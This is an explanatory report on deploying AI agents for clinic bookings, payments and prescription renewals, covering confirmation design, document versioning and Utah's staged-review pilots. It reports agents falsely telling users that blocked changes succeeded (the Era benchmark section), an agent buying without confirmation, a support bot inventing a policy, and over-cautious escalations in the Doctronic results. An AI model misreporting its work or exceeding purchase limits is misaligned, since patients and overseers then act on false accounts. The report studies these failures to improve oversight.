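The system with the highest completion rate, GPT-Realtime-1.5, left the database in the correct state in 74 percent of conversations but broke a rule in 69 percent, so it did both in at least 43 percent. Some of the violations in those conversations were minor, but a clinic that checks only the calendar would miss all of them.

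The system with the lowest violation rate, 28 percent, finished only 66 percent of its conversations. An agent that stops partway through a conversation has fewer chances to break a rule, so the low rate is weaker evidence that the system follows the rules.

One system stopped responding in 300 of its 1,065 conversations. In 52 percent of those cases, or about one in seven of all its conversations, the caller had just given a short reply such as "yes" or "no". A patient who agrees to pay $50 and then hears nothing can't tell whether she has paid, and she is likely to call again. The clinic therefore needs an idempotency key that works across calls to avoid charging her twice.

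Voice agents also misread details aloud. One dropped the last digit of a ten-digit number, and another repeatedly read the airport code LAX as "LEX". If a clinic's agent has the right time in its records but says the wrong one, the patient agrees to a time that the agent won't book. Testers should listen to recordings, because the agent's text can be correct when its speech isn't.

### Eggs for $31

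In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart without asking him to confirm. The eggs cost $31.43 with delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before purchases and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

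The failure wasn't very surprising. OpenAI's system card for Operator, published the month before, reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the test cases that called for it. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so every time.

A clinic can set its payment program to reject any charge that doesn't come with a stored confirmation of the same amount. On the phone, software must also recognise whether the caller has agreed, which is hard because a reply like "yes, but how much is it?" isn't agreement. For a payment, the agent could ask the caller to press 1 to confirm. Fowler's case is harder because the shop ran the checkout, but the agent's developer could still have withheld Fowler's card details from the agent until he approved the total.

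### The habit of saying yes

People who have to confirm everything soon stop paying attention. Staff who review agents' work approve requests automatically when there are too many, and patients will probably do the same. If the agent asks "Is that right?" after each of the name, date, place and card number, the caller may say yes to the deposit before she has heard the amount. On this view, confirmation mainly gives the clinic a record to cite when something goes wrong.

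The best approach is for the agent to ask for confirmation only when it is about to commit to a change. Looking up slots changes nothing, and a hold expires by itself, so neither needs confirmation. The Monday caller then gets one question that covers the new time, the loss of her old slot and the deposit. If she also asks the agent to cancel a different appointment, it should ask about that separately, because a single yes to two unrelated changes would leave it unclear what she agreed to.

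*CASEL* (2026) similarly chooses which actions to check by estimating how likely each one is to fail and how much harm that would do. For the riskiest actions, the available checks include trying a reversible action in a safe copy of the system and asking a person to approve an irreversible one. In its simulation, 14 percent of actions are irreversible and 28 percent are reversible changes, a far larger share of write actions than in the SABER tests. The failure rates are also invented, so the simulation is useful for comparing ways to allocate checks, but not for estimating how often a real agent needs one.

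Patients may still say yes carelessly, even to a single, well-timed question. A clinic can measure how often this happens by having the agent read back the wrong day in some test calls with volunteers and counting how many object. If 30 out of 100 don't object, the clinic shouldn't treat a yes as strong evidence that the details are right. It could text patients after each change and give them an easy way to reverse it when reversal is still possible.

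### Agents that report work they haven't done

A transaction ends with the agent telling the caller what happened, and even the newest models get this wrong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated companies with copies of ten business systems, such as the customer-support program Zendesk and the chat program Slack. Each model attempted 41 tasks three times. Software between the agent and these systems let the agent read everything and blocked every change. In most tasks, the software also told the agent that the request had been refused and nothing had changed.

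In one task, an employee asks the agent to escalate a support ticket by raising its priority, adding an internal note and posting a notice in a Slack channel. The software blocks all three steps. The agent should then tell the employee that none of them took effect, not that it has escalated the ticket. Sadon and colleagues don't report how often models failed this task. In a similar one, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and inform the clinic. In 10 of 57 runs, it told the clinic that the record was up to date after the software had refused the change. A nurse who believed that message might give the patient a drug that causes an allergic reaction.

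Across all tasks, the models made false claims about actions or records in 290 of 2,304 completed runs, or about 13 percent, and every model did so at least once. The tasks were designed to provoke mistakes, so this rate isn't an estimate of everyday performance. Most of the decisions also rest on one person's reading of each flagged run, and the benchmark runs on the researchers' own commercial product.

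One grading rule is too lenient for a clinic's purposes and makes the result look better than it should. When an agent sent a change and a message reporting its success at the same time, the researchers didn't count the message as a false claim if the change was then refused, because the agent couldn't yet have known it would fail. That is a fair way to judge honesty, but the customer still receives a false message. A clinic should count this as a failure and have its software withhold any success message until the software has read the new record.

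A good result in one kind of work is also weak evidence of how an agent will do in another. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of violations of any kind, at 22 percent, but it committed a violation in 12 of 18 runs involving refunds and orders. GPT-6 Astra had a similar overall rate but no violations in those tasks. A clinic that wants an agent to take deposits should therefore test it on that task.

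Sadon and colleagues advise companies to verify an agent's claim that a task is done. A company should keep its own record of what each tool returned and check the business system for any change the agent reports. For the Monday call, the software could also supply the agent's final sentence, filling in the time and amount from the records. The agent would sound a little stiffer, but it couldn't announce a booking that doesn't exist.

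Neither the Era tests nor EVA-Bench covers the case where a payment succeeds but the reply never reaches the agent. In the Era tests no change ever takes effect, and EVA-Bench's simulated tools don't reproduce the partial or delayed responses of real systems. An agent could therefore do well on both and still charge a patient twice by retrying a payment that had already gone through.

### Signed payment mandates

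When a patient's own AI assistant pays the deposit, the clinic can't ask her to confirm the payment aloud. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, instead uses a mandate, a digital record that she signs with a cryptographic key.

In the original version of the protocol, a cart mandate covers purchases that the buyer is present to approve. The clinic first signs an offer, such as a scan on Tuesday at 10:20 with a $50 deposit. The patient then sees the offer on her phone and signs it too. An intent mandate covers purchases made while she is away. She signs her conditions in advance, such as any morning next week for up to $60, and the agent may buy whatever meets them. A payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

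A valid cart mandate is strong evidence that someone with access to the patient's key approved this exact offer and that nobody has altered it since. In a dispute, either she or the clinic could use it to show that she had agreed to $50, not $500. It doesn't prove that she read the offer, that she was the one holding the phone, or that this was the right scan for her. Her signature also doesn't stop the clinic from charging her twice, so the clinic or the payment company has to record that it has already used the mandate.

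An intent mandate proves much less. If the assistant books the only morning when she can't come, the booking may still meet the conditions she signed. With a cart mandate, Fowler would have had to approve the $31.43 purchase, and he would presumably have refused. An intent mandate to buy "a dozen eggs, delivered" with no price limit would have allowed it. The protocol can reliably enforce a limit such as $60, but only if someone has thought to set one.

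### Who bears the cost of a mistake

American law already lets people undo some mistakes in transactions that nobody reviews. Under Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, an individual can avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The act defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to include ordinary automated programs. The individual must also notify the other party promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

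Suppose the caller says "Tuesday the 13th" when she means the 20th. If the agent books the 13th and takes the deposit without reading the date back, she may be able to cancel and recover her $50. She can't rely on this rule if the agent read the date back and asked her to confirm, because she had a chance to correct the mistake. A clinic therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to state the details before booking or charging. It can't remove this protection through its terms and conditions.

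The rule covers only the individual's own errors. If a caller says the 20th and the clinic's agent hears the 13th, the mistake isn't the caller's, and the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake. The act's drafters didn't have conversations with language models in mind. When a caller mumbles and the agent guesses, it may be hard to tell who made the error, and a recording of the call would be the best evidence.

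The law is less clear when the patient's own assistant gets the date wrong. The act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knows about it at the time. But section 10 protects an individual from "an error made by the individual", and a court might decide that a mistake by her software doesn't qualify. She could then be bound by a booking she never saw and wouldn't have approved.

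## Keeping track of which version of the rules and facts the agent used

If the agent quotes a deposit from last year's price list, the clinic's software can charge the Monday evening caller the amount she agreed to and still charge the wrong amount. Rechecking the price just before charging her catches that error, but it doesn't catch outdated advice about her blood thinner. If the agent has an old copy of the radiology department's preparation sheet, its advice can be wrong even if it reads the sheet correctly and the caller follows the advice correctly.

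To identify a source version, the clinic has to record its exact text, the owner who may change or withdraw it, when it takes effect, when it ends, and where it applies. For example, version 7 of the preparation sheet might belong to the head of radiology, take effect on March 1, have no end date yet, and apply at the main hospital but not at a smaller site. If a sheet has no owner, nobody is responsible for entering its end date. The newest text isn't always the right one, since the department may upload April's sheet in the last week of March.

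### Four things that can change

The clinic also needs to record the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools, because a change to any of these can invalidate an earlier test result.

| What changes | Example | Why an earlier pass may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Radiology changes how long before a biopsy patients stop a drug | The old correct answer is now a wrong one |
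| Model | The supplier switches to a newer model | The new model may read the same sheet differently |
| Instructions | Someone adds "always follow the clinic's documents" | The agent may now follow an old page it used to ignore |
| Tools | The document search returns one passage instead of three | The agent no longer sees the exception for kidney disease |

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured almost exactly the case in the third row. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and asked them again with one outdated document. A Qwen model then got 37 percent wrong, and 75 percent when the researchers added an instruction to follow the document. For a Llama model, the share rose from 30 to 66 percent. A clinic would write such an instruction to stop the agent from improvising, and it would be a good one if the documents were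 current.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot the same cases on different dates and found that answers from the same chatbot varied. Some of this variation may be the ordinary randomness of language models, but a clinic can't rule out an update to the model unless it knows which version it is using. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots for rheumatology patients in Germany and reported the dated version of GPT-4o behind them, along with the settings that control randomness. A clinic should ask its supplier for a fixed, dated version and for notice before it changes.

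### Four ways to get the answer wrong

When the agent gives a patient a wrong answer, the clinic has to find out why, because the fix depends on the cause. The agent may have used an outdated source, had two conflicting sources, misread the right source, or had no source.

#### Outdated sources

Even very good models follow outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues built a benchmark of 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, with genuine documents from before and after each change. GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. The open models tested, which anyone can download, followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials. Because models are good at using the documents they are given, the clinic has to control which documents those are.

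A patient or nurse may not notice that the agent's advice is outdated, because the agent can give plausible reasons for it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outdated cancer advice is harder to detect when it comes with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline.

Letting the model answer from memory does not solve the problem. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where medical guidelines had changed. GPT-5 picked the current answer 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent. Supplying the current text helps much more. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports on GPT-4's advice a few days after the World Health Organization changed its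 hepatitis B guidelines. The advice agreed with the new version 51 percent of the time without the text and 91 percent with it. That study used only five invented cases and an old model, but the direction of the effect is unsurprising.

#### Conflicting sources

Adding the new sheet without removing the old one creates a conflict. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that had changed between editions of Wikipedia. Including an outdated passage beside the current one cut the models' performance by at least 20 percent, even though each passage carried the date of its last change and the models were instructed to prefer the latest information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

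Two documents that are both in force can also conflict. For instance, the preparation sheet and the appointment letter might give different times for the last tablet. The agent can't tell from their dates which is right, so the documents' owners have to decide.

#### Misreading the right source

An agent can also get the answer wrong when it has the right text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and the text of the new guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 percent of the changes, but only 77.9 percent of its answers included everything that had changed. For the weakest model, that second figure was 50.7 percent. Typical faults were leaving out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applies to, or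 stating a weak recommendation as a strong one.

Many of these omissions are harmless, and 91.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But when two clinicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model, in a sample that deliberately included more difficult cases than usual, 61 of the 144 incomplete answers were clinically wrong. Telling that model to prioritize the revised text made it repeat outdated content less often, but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. Another AI model did most of the grading, so the percentages may not be exact. Perfect record-keeping won't fix this fault, so the clinic has to test whether the agent applies each important change correctly.

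#### No source at all

A model may invent a document if none covers the question. In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues asked three chatbots which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells. DeepSeek invented a reference in 82 of 93 answers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In the best-known legal case about a company's chatbot, the chatbot's answer conflicted with a page on the company's own website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site. According to that page, the airline didn't accept requests after the customer had travelled.

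Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and another back to Vancouver, and applied for the reduced rate within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check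 one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. This small-claims decision from British Columbia doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would easily apply to a clinic's agent.

Whether versioning would have prevented the dispute depends on why the chatbot gave this answer. The decision doesn't explain this, because Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. If the chatbot had an old copy of the policy, an end date could have kept that copy out of use. If someone had written the chatbot's text separately from the web page, drawing both from one approved text would have removed the conflict. If a model misread the current page, neither measure would have helped.

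Versioning would have improved Air Canada's evidence. The tribunal saw the chatbot's words in a screenshot that Moffatt provided. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document setting out its conditions of carriage, but this defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant text. With an archive, it could have produced the clause in force on the day of the booking. That might have helped its argument about the contract, but it wouldn't have made the chatbot's answer accurate.

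### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI bot called "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as stating that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users began cancelling their subscriptions as the story spread. A co-founder apologised for the bot's answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

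Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, and its chatbot was wrong about when customers could apply. One executive quoted by Goldman instead describes the chatbot as citing a refund policy that didn't exist, which is what happened at Cursor. The policy in Sam's email had no source, so checking that every source is current would not have stopped the email. Cursor needed a rule that the bot may state a policy only if the software can attach an approved passage, and must otherwise pass the question to a person. Passing these questions on would also have alerted staff to the bug sooner.

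### Keeping old text away from the agent

The clinic can prevent most outdated answers by filtering documents before they reach the model. An owner approves each document and records when and where it applies. When a patient asks a question, the software excludes every document that isn't in force for her clinic on the relevant date, then searches the rest.

The order matters because an ordinary document search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question. Two editions of a preparation sheet may differ by a single number, so they will rank about equally. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes this as a search that accounts for the question but not the version. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, ranking newer documents higher reduced the harm from outdated documents by only 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, and wrong dates could make the search favour the outdated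 document.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that helps staff at Chinese public-service counters answer questions from about 73,000 official documents. The system records each document's issuer, dates, region and any replacement. Before answering, it removes documents that don't apply, and it declines to answer if the remaining ones aren't sufficient. On 200 questions it scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for a service where the operator just uploads its documents. Wang and colleagues sell the system. The two systems also use different models and search methods, so the filter may not account for the whole gap.

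If someone enters the wrong end date, strict filtering hides the right document and the agent can't answer. This is usually better than answering from an outdated document. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, models with no relevant passage tended to respond that they didn't know, while models with only an outdated passage often gave a confident wrong answer. The German rheumatology chatbots, limited to the latest valid guideline for each disease, responded that they couldn't answer in 263 of 6,291 exchanges. A rheumatologist found that the guideline did contain the answer in 45 of those cases, under 1 percent of all exchanges.

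Even the latest guideline can be out of date. One user of the German chatbots commented that two drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved for ankylosing spondylitis, presumably because the chatbot's guideline was older than the approvals. A document's owner therefore has to set a date for reviewing it, even if nobody has published a replacement.

If the software can't filter out an old document, it should at least attach a plain statement of when the text stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same historical text and changed only the date of the question. Dates alone made little difference. Once the researchers stated when the text had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. The smaller models improved less.

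#### An instruction that changes at 9:00

Suppose a large health system's agents receive 40 calls an hour, day and night, about one blood-thinner instruction. The radiology department changes the instruction sheet at 9 a.m., but the agents' copy refreshes only at midnight. Over those 15 hours, the agents give 600 callers the old instruction. Refreshing every hour would reduce this to at most 40. Checking the sheet's status before each answer would prevent almost all outdated answers. For changes that aren't urgent, the department could upload the new sheet in advance and have it take effect at midnight.

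Replacing the sheet in the main folder doesn't remove every copy. The old text may survive in the search index, in a cache (a temporary store of recent results), in a list of ready-made answers, or in notes the agent keeps about a patient. A call that began at 8:58 may still have the old sheet in the model's input at 9:05. Past replies to patients may also contain the old text. The error checker that Chen and colleagues built at Stanford retrieves earlier clinicians' replies by doctor, department, specialty and similarity, with no cutoff date for old replies. Their archive covered only about three months, but if a clinic kept one for years, the checker could mark correct new advice as an error.

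For every answer, the software should store the passages that the model received, the time, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. A web address isn't enough, because the page will change. Withdrawn text should move to an archive that staff can search but the agent can't. After the 9:00 change, the clinic could use these records to list the 600 callers and ring those who haven't yet had their scan.

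#### Papers that journals retract

A journal retracts a paper when it can no longer stand behind the results, often after thousands of people have downloaded it. Language models often fail to identify retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted articles. In more than 80 percent of cases, each model answered that the article had not been retracted.

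Online tools also have trouble with retracted papers. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools made specifically for research didn't do this for any paper. The tests took place in mid-2025, and paid or newer versions may do better. Even so, a clinic shouldn't ask the model whether a study is still valid. Ordinary software can check the clinic's approved sources against a public list of retractions every night.

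### Retesting after a change

Each test call should list the sources it depends on. When the preparation sheet changes, someone has to update the correct answers for the calls that depend on it, and the software can then rerun those calls automatically. A new model, new instructions or a changed tool could affect any call, so the clinic has to rerun the whole test.

This takes little work for bookings but a lot for medical answers. If clinicians needed 300 hours to grade the first release test, they won't do it again every month. As a compromise, they can read every new answer to the high-stakes questions and, for the rest, only the answers whose meaning has changed. An unchanged answer may now be wrong if its source has changed. Until the agent passes, the clinic should stop it from taking the affected type of action without review.

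### Four release tests

Before release, testers should change a rule while the agent is running. They could raise the deposit to $63, an amount the model can't produce from memory, and ask about it repeatedly by phone and chat until every answer is right. The time between the change and the last wrong answer shows how long the agent keeps using old text in practice. Testers should also try subtler changes, such as a new exception for patients with kidney disease, because Zeng and colleagues found that models often detect a change without applying all of it.

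Next, testers should let a page expire without replacing it. The agent should then tell the caller that it has no current instruction and pass the question to a nurse. If it repeats the old instruction, testers need to find out whether the instruction came from a leftover copy of the page or from the model's memory.

To test for conflicts, testers can plant a contradiction between two documents that are both in force. The agent should alert the documents' owners and hand over the call, unless the clinic has a rule for which document prevails. Testers should also include some pairs that only look contradictory, such as sheets for two different sites, to catch agents that hand over every such call because they don't recognize where each sheet applies.

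Finally, someone who didn't build the system should pick an answer from three months ago and reconstruct it from the stored records, including the exact text the agent relied on. Asking the agent the same question again isn't a reliable check, because the supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same model may answer differently. Asking a model what the old rule was is also unreliable. In the study by Guan and colleagues, models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate on past guidelines as on current ones.

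### When the patient relied on the previous version

Suppose the agent tells a patient on Monday that she can get her deposit back if she cancels a day ahead, and she books and pays. On Tuesday the clinic extends the notice period to three days, and on Wednesday she calls to cancel Friday's appointment. If the agent checks only the current policy, it will refuse the refund. It should apply the policy in force when she booked, so the booking has to record the version number of its terms. The current version is wrong for some questions, so the clinic has to decide which date counts for each type of rule.

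The case is harder if the agent's information was already out of date when it made the promise. Suppose the clinic raises the deposit from $50 to $60 at 9:00, and 600 callers hear the old price before midnight. Honouring it costs the clinic $6,000. One objection is that a patient who asked a nurse instead would pay $10 more. That is unfair, but the unfairness is small and the clinic caused it. Another objection is that people may start to claim promises nobody made, but staff can check the stored record of what the agent told each caller. The reasoning in Moffatt's case also favours the caller if she relied on the wrong price and lost money as a result.

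The clinic can't honour a medical answer this way. A patient who heard the old blood-thinner instruction last Thursday for a scan this Friday got an answer that was correct at the time, but she will act on it after the change. She isn't among the 600 who called after 9:00, so a search for answers that were outdated when given won't find her. The clinic has to search its records for everyone who received the old version and whose scan is still to come, and a nurse should ring them before they take or skip the next tablet.

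## Removing human review in stages

No test before release can find all of an agent's failures, because some appear only when it deals with real patients and others only when nobody corrects its mistakes. An organisation can limit the damage by removing human review in stages. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with AI systems that renew prescriptions, and since October with one that writes new prescriptions.

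### Five stages

A clinic that wants an agent to renew prescriptions can start by giving it several thousand requests that staff have already decided and comparing its decisions with theirs. This costs little, harms nobody and finds common errors. But the records contain only what staff asked and wrote down at the time, so the test can't show whether the agent would have asked the right questions.

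Next, the agent can run in the background while staff treat patients as usual. It receives each day's requests but only logs its decisions. The clinic learns whether the agent can handle live data, such as a blood test that arrives a day late or a dose that a doctor changed an hour ago. Because staff decide without seeing the agent's answers, this stage also gives the fairest comparison between the agent and staff.

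In the third stage, the agent deals with patients, but a clinician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The clinic now finds out how patients behave with the agent. Some will upload a blurred photo of the label, or report no side effects because they don't know that a dry cough can be one. The clinic still can't tell how patients would fare with the agent alone, because the clinician corrects some of the agent's mistakes.

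The clinic can find that out in the fourth stage, when renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a clinician checks every one soon afterwards. It can count how often pharmacists query a renewal, how often patients come to harm, and how often staff catch a mistake before the patient takes the first tablet. In the fifth stage, clinicians check only a sample, so the number of renewals can grow without more reviewers. The larger number may reveal harms too rare to appear among the first thousand.

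A system should go back a stage when the evidence that justified its last advance no longer holds. After a seriously harmful renewal, the clinic should return to reviewing renewals for that type of drug before they are issued, until it knows the cause. It should test a new model on the past cases and run it silently again. A newly added drug should start at the first stage while the others stay at their current stages. If reviewers miss half of the planted errors, the clinic has to repeat the stage even if the agent did nothing wrong.

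The clinic should write these rules before it starts and keep enough reviewers to carry them out. If it reassigns the nurses who approved refills and then returns to prior review, patients will wait.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic runs an AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month contract with two Utah state bodies. The contract is publicly available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, as long as the company follows the contract.

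The AI is allowed to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and several drugs that the Monday evening caller might take to prevent clots. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside company that meets IAL2, a federal standard for checking identity at enrolment. She then uploads a photo of the bottle or label, and the software checks that the name matches hers. It also queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks why she takes the drug and whether it works, and asks about side effects,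 allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

If the AI can't match the patient to the label, it tells her it can't help and gives her a technical support email address, which falls short of a proper handover. A patient whose bottle carries her maiden name could therefore run out of tablets without any clinician knowing she had asked for more.

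The contract sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that physicians check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires them to check every case.

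The contract omits the first two of the five stages. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2 percent of the time. Planning urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug somebody has taken for years, and the company's two founders co-wrote the study. The contract also names the measures that physicians will track, such as their rate of agreement with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

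### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions

Under the signed contract, the threshold for ending human review is a number of patients, regardless of which drug they take. However, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and Medical Economics (2026) gave a similar account.

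The state later adopted a rule close to the press version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The FAQ's description of the old rule differs slightly from the contract, which sets the threshold in patients rather than prescriptions.

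The new rule is much better. Under the old rule, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs came to little more than one per drug, and most of them would probably have taken common drugs such as statins. The AI could have renewed blood thinners on its own after a physician had checked only one or two of those renewals. If the AI makes no seriously harmful recommendation in 250 prescriptions for a group, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the rate of such recommendations in that group at 1.2 percent.

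Counting prescriptions has a drawback, though. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once for a second or third drug. The 250 prescriptions in a group may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, and errors in one patient's history would affect all of that patient's prescriptions.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

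Out of 100 requests, the AI would therefore have renewed six or seven that the first physician wasn't ready to renew, and escalated about nine that the physician thought it could have renewed. The first kind of disagreement matters more for safety, but the second makes patients wait.

A second physician reviewed each case in which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91 to 97 percent. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97 percent figure and calls the results very reasonable. But because only the disagreements were reviewed again, the second review could only raise the figure. The second physicians overruled about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, so they would probably also have objected to some renewals that the first had approved.

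Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the 91 percent comes from 100 recommendations, the true rate could range from about 84 to 96 percent. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be 89 to 93 percent.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the pilot after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

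No public evidence shows that prior review had ended by December 2026. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. In late October, the office's FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase two. As far as the public record shows, a physician has approved every renewal, although Becker's wrote in January that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement".

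### Stricter terms for later pilots

Utah's later agreements, with Legion Health and Nolla Health, include the pass marks that its agreement with Doctronic lacks. Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Nolla's AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out Legion's terms, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives Nolla's patient numbers.

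| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample afterwards | 5 to 10 percent | Random sample | At least 10 percent |
| Agreement needed | No figure in the signed contract | Over 98 percent, then over 99 percent | At least 95 percent |

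Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would fail both of the other tests, and even its 97 percent rate would fail Legion's. The pilots may count agreement differently, but the state should explain why the company with the longest drug list has no published pass mark.

Nolla's 95 percent agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 89 to 98 percent. An AI with a true rate of 92 percent would have an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be near 3 percent, by the 3/n rule. The office's FAQ requires the agreement rate across "hundreds of cases", which would be stronger evidence than HealthDay's figure of 100 patients. With 475 agreements in 500 cases, the range for the true agreement rate narrows to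 about 93 to 97 percent.

Legion's second test is much stricter than its first. An AI that agrees with physicians 98.5 percent of the time has about a two in three chance of passing the first test, which allows up to four disagreements in 250, but only about a 7 percent chance of passing the second, which allows up to nine in 1,000.

Nolla must also complete its first stage without missing a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne for which the AI must refuse to prescribe. If ten of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing as many as one in four such patients overall. The state could get much better evidence by having testers pose as pregnant patients, including some who don't mention the pregnancy until the AI asks.

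A shorter trial is easier to justify for acne than for blood thinners. Nolla is allowed to prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and its chief executive says the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, according to the FAQ. But the AI also makes the diagnosis, and a patient who mistakes another skin disease for acne may have no earlier diagnosis from a doctor that would reveal the mistake.

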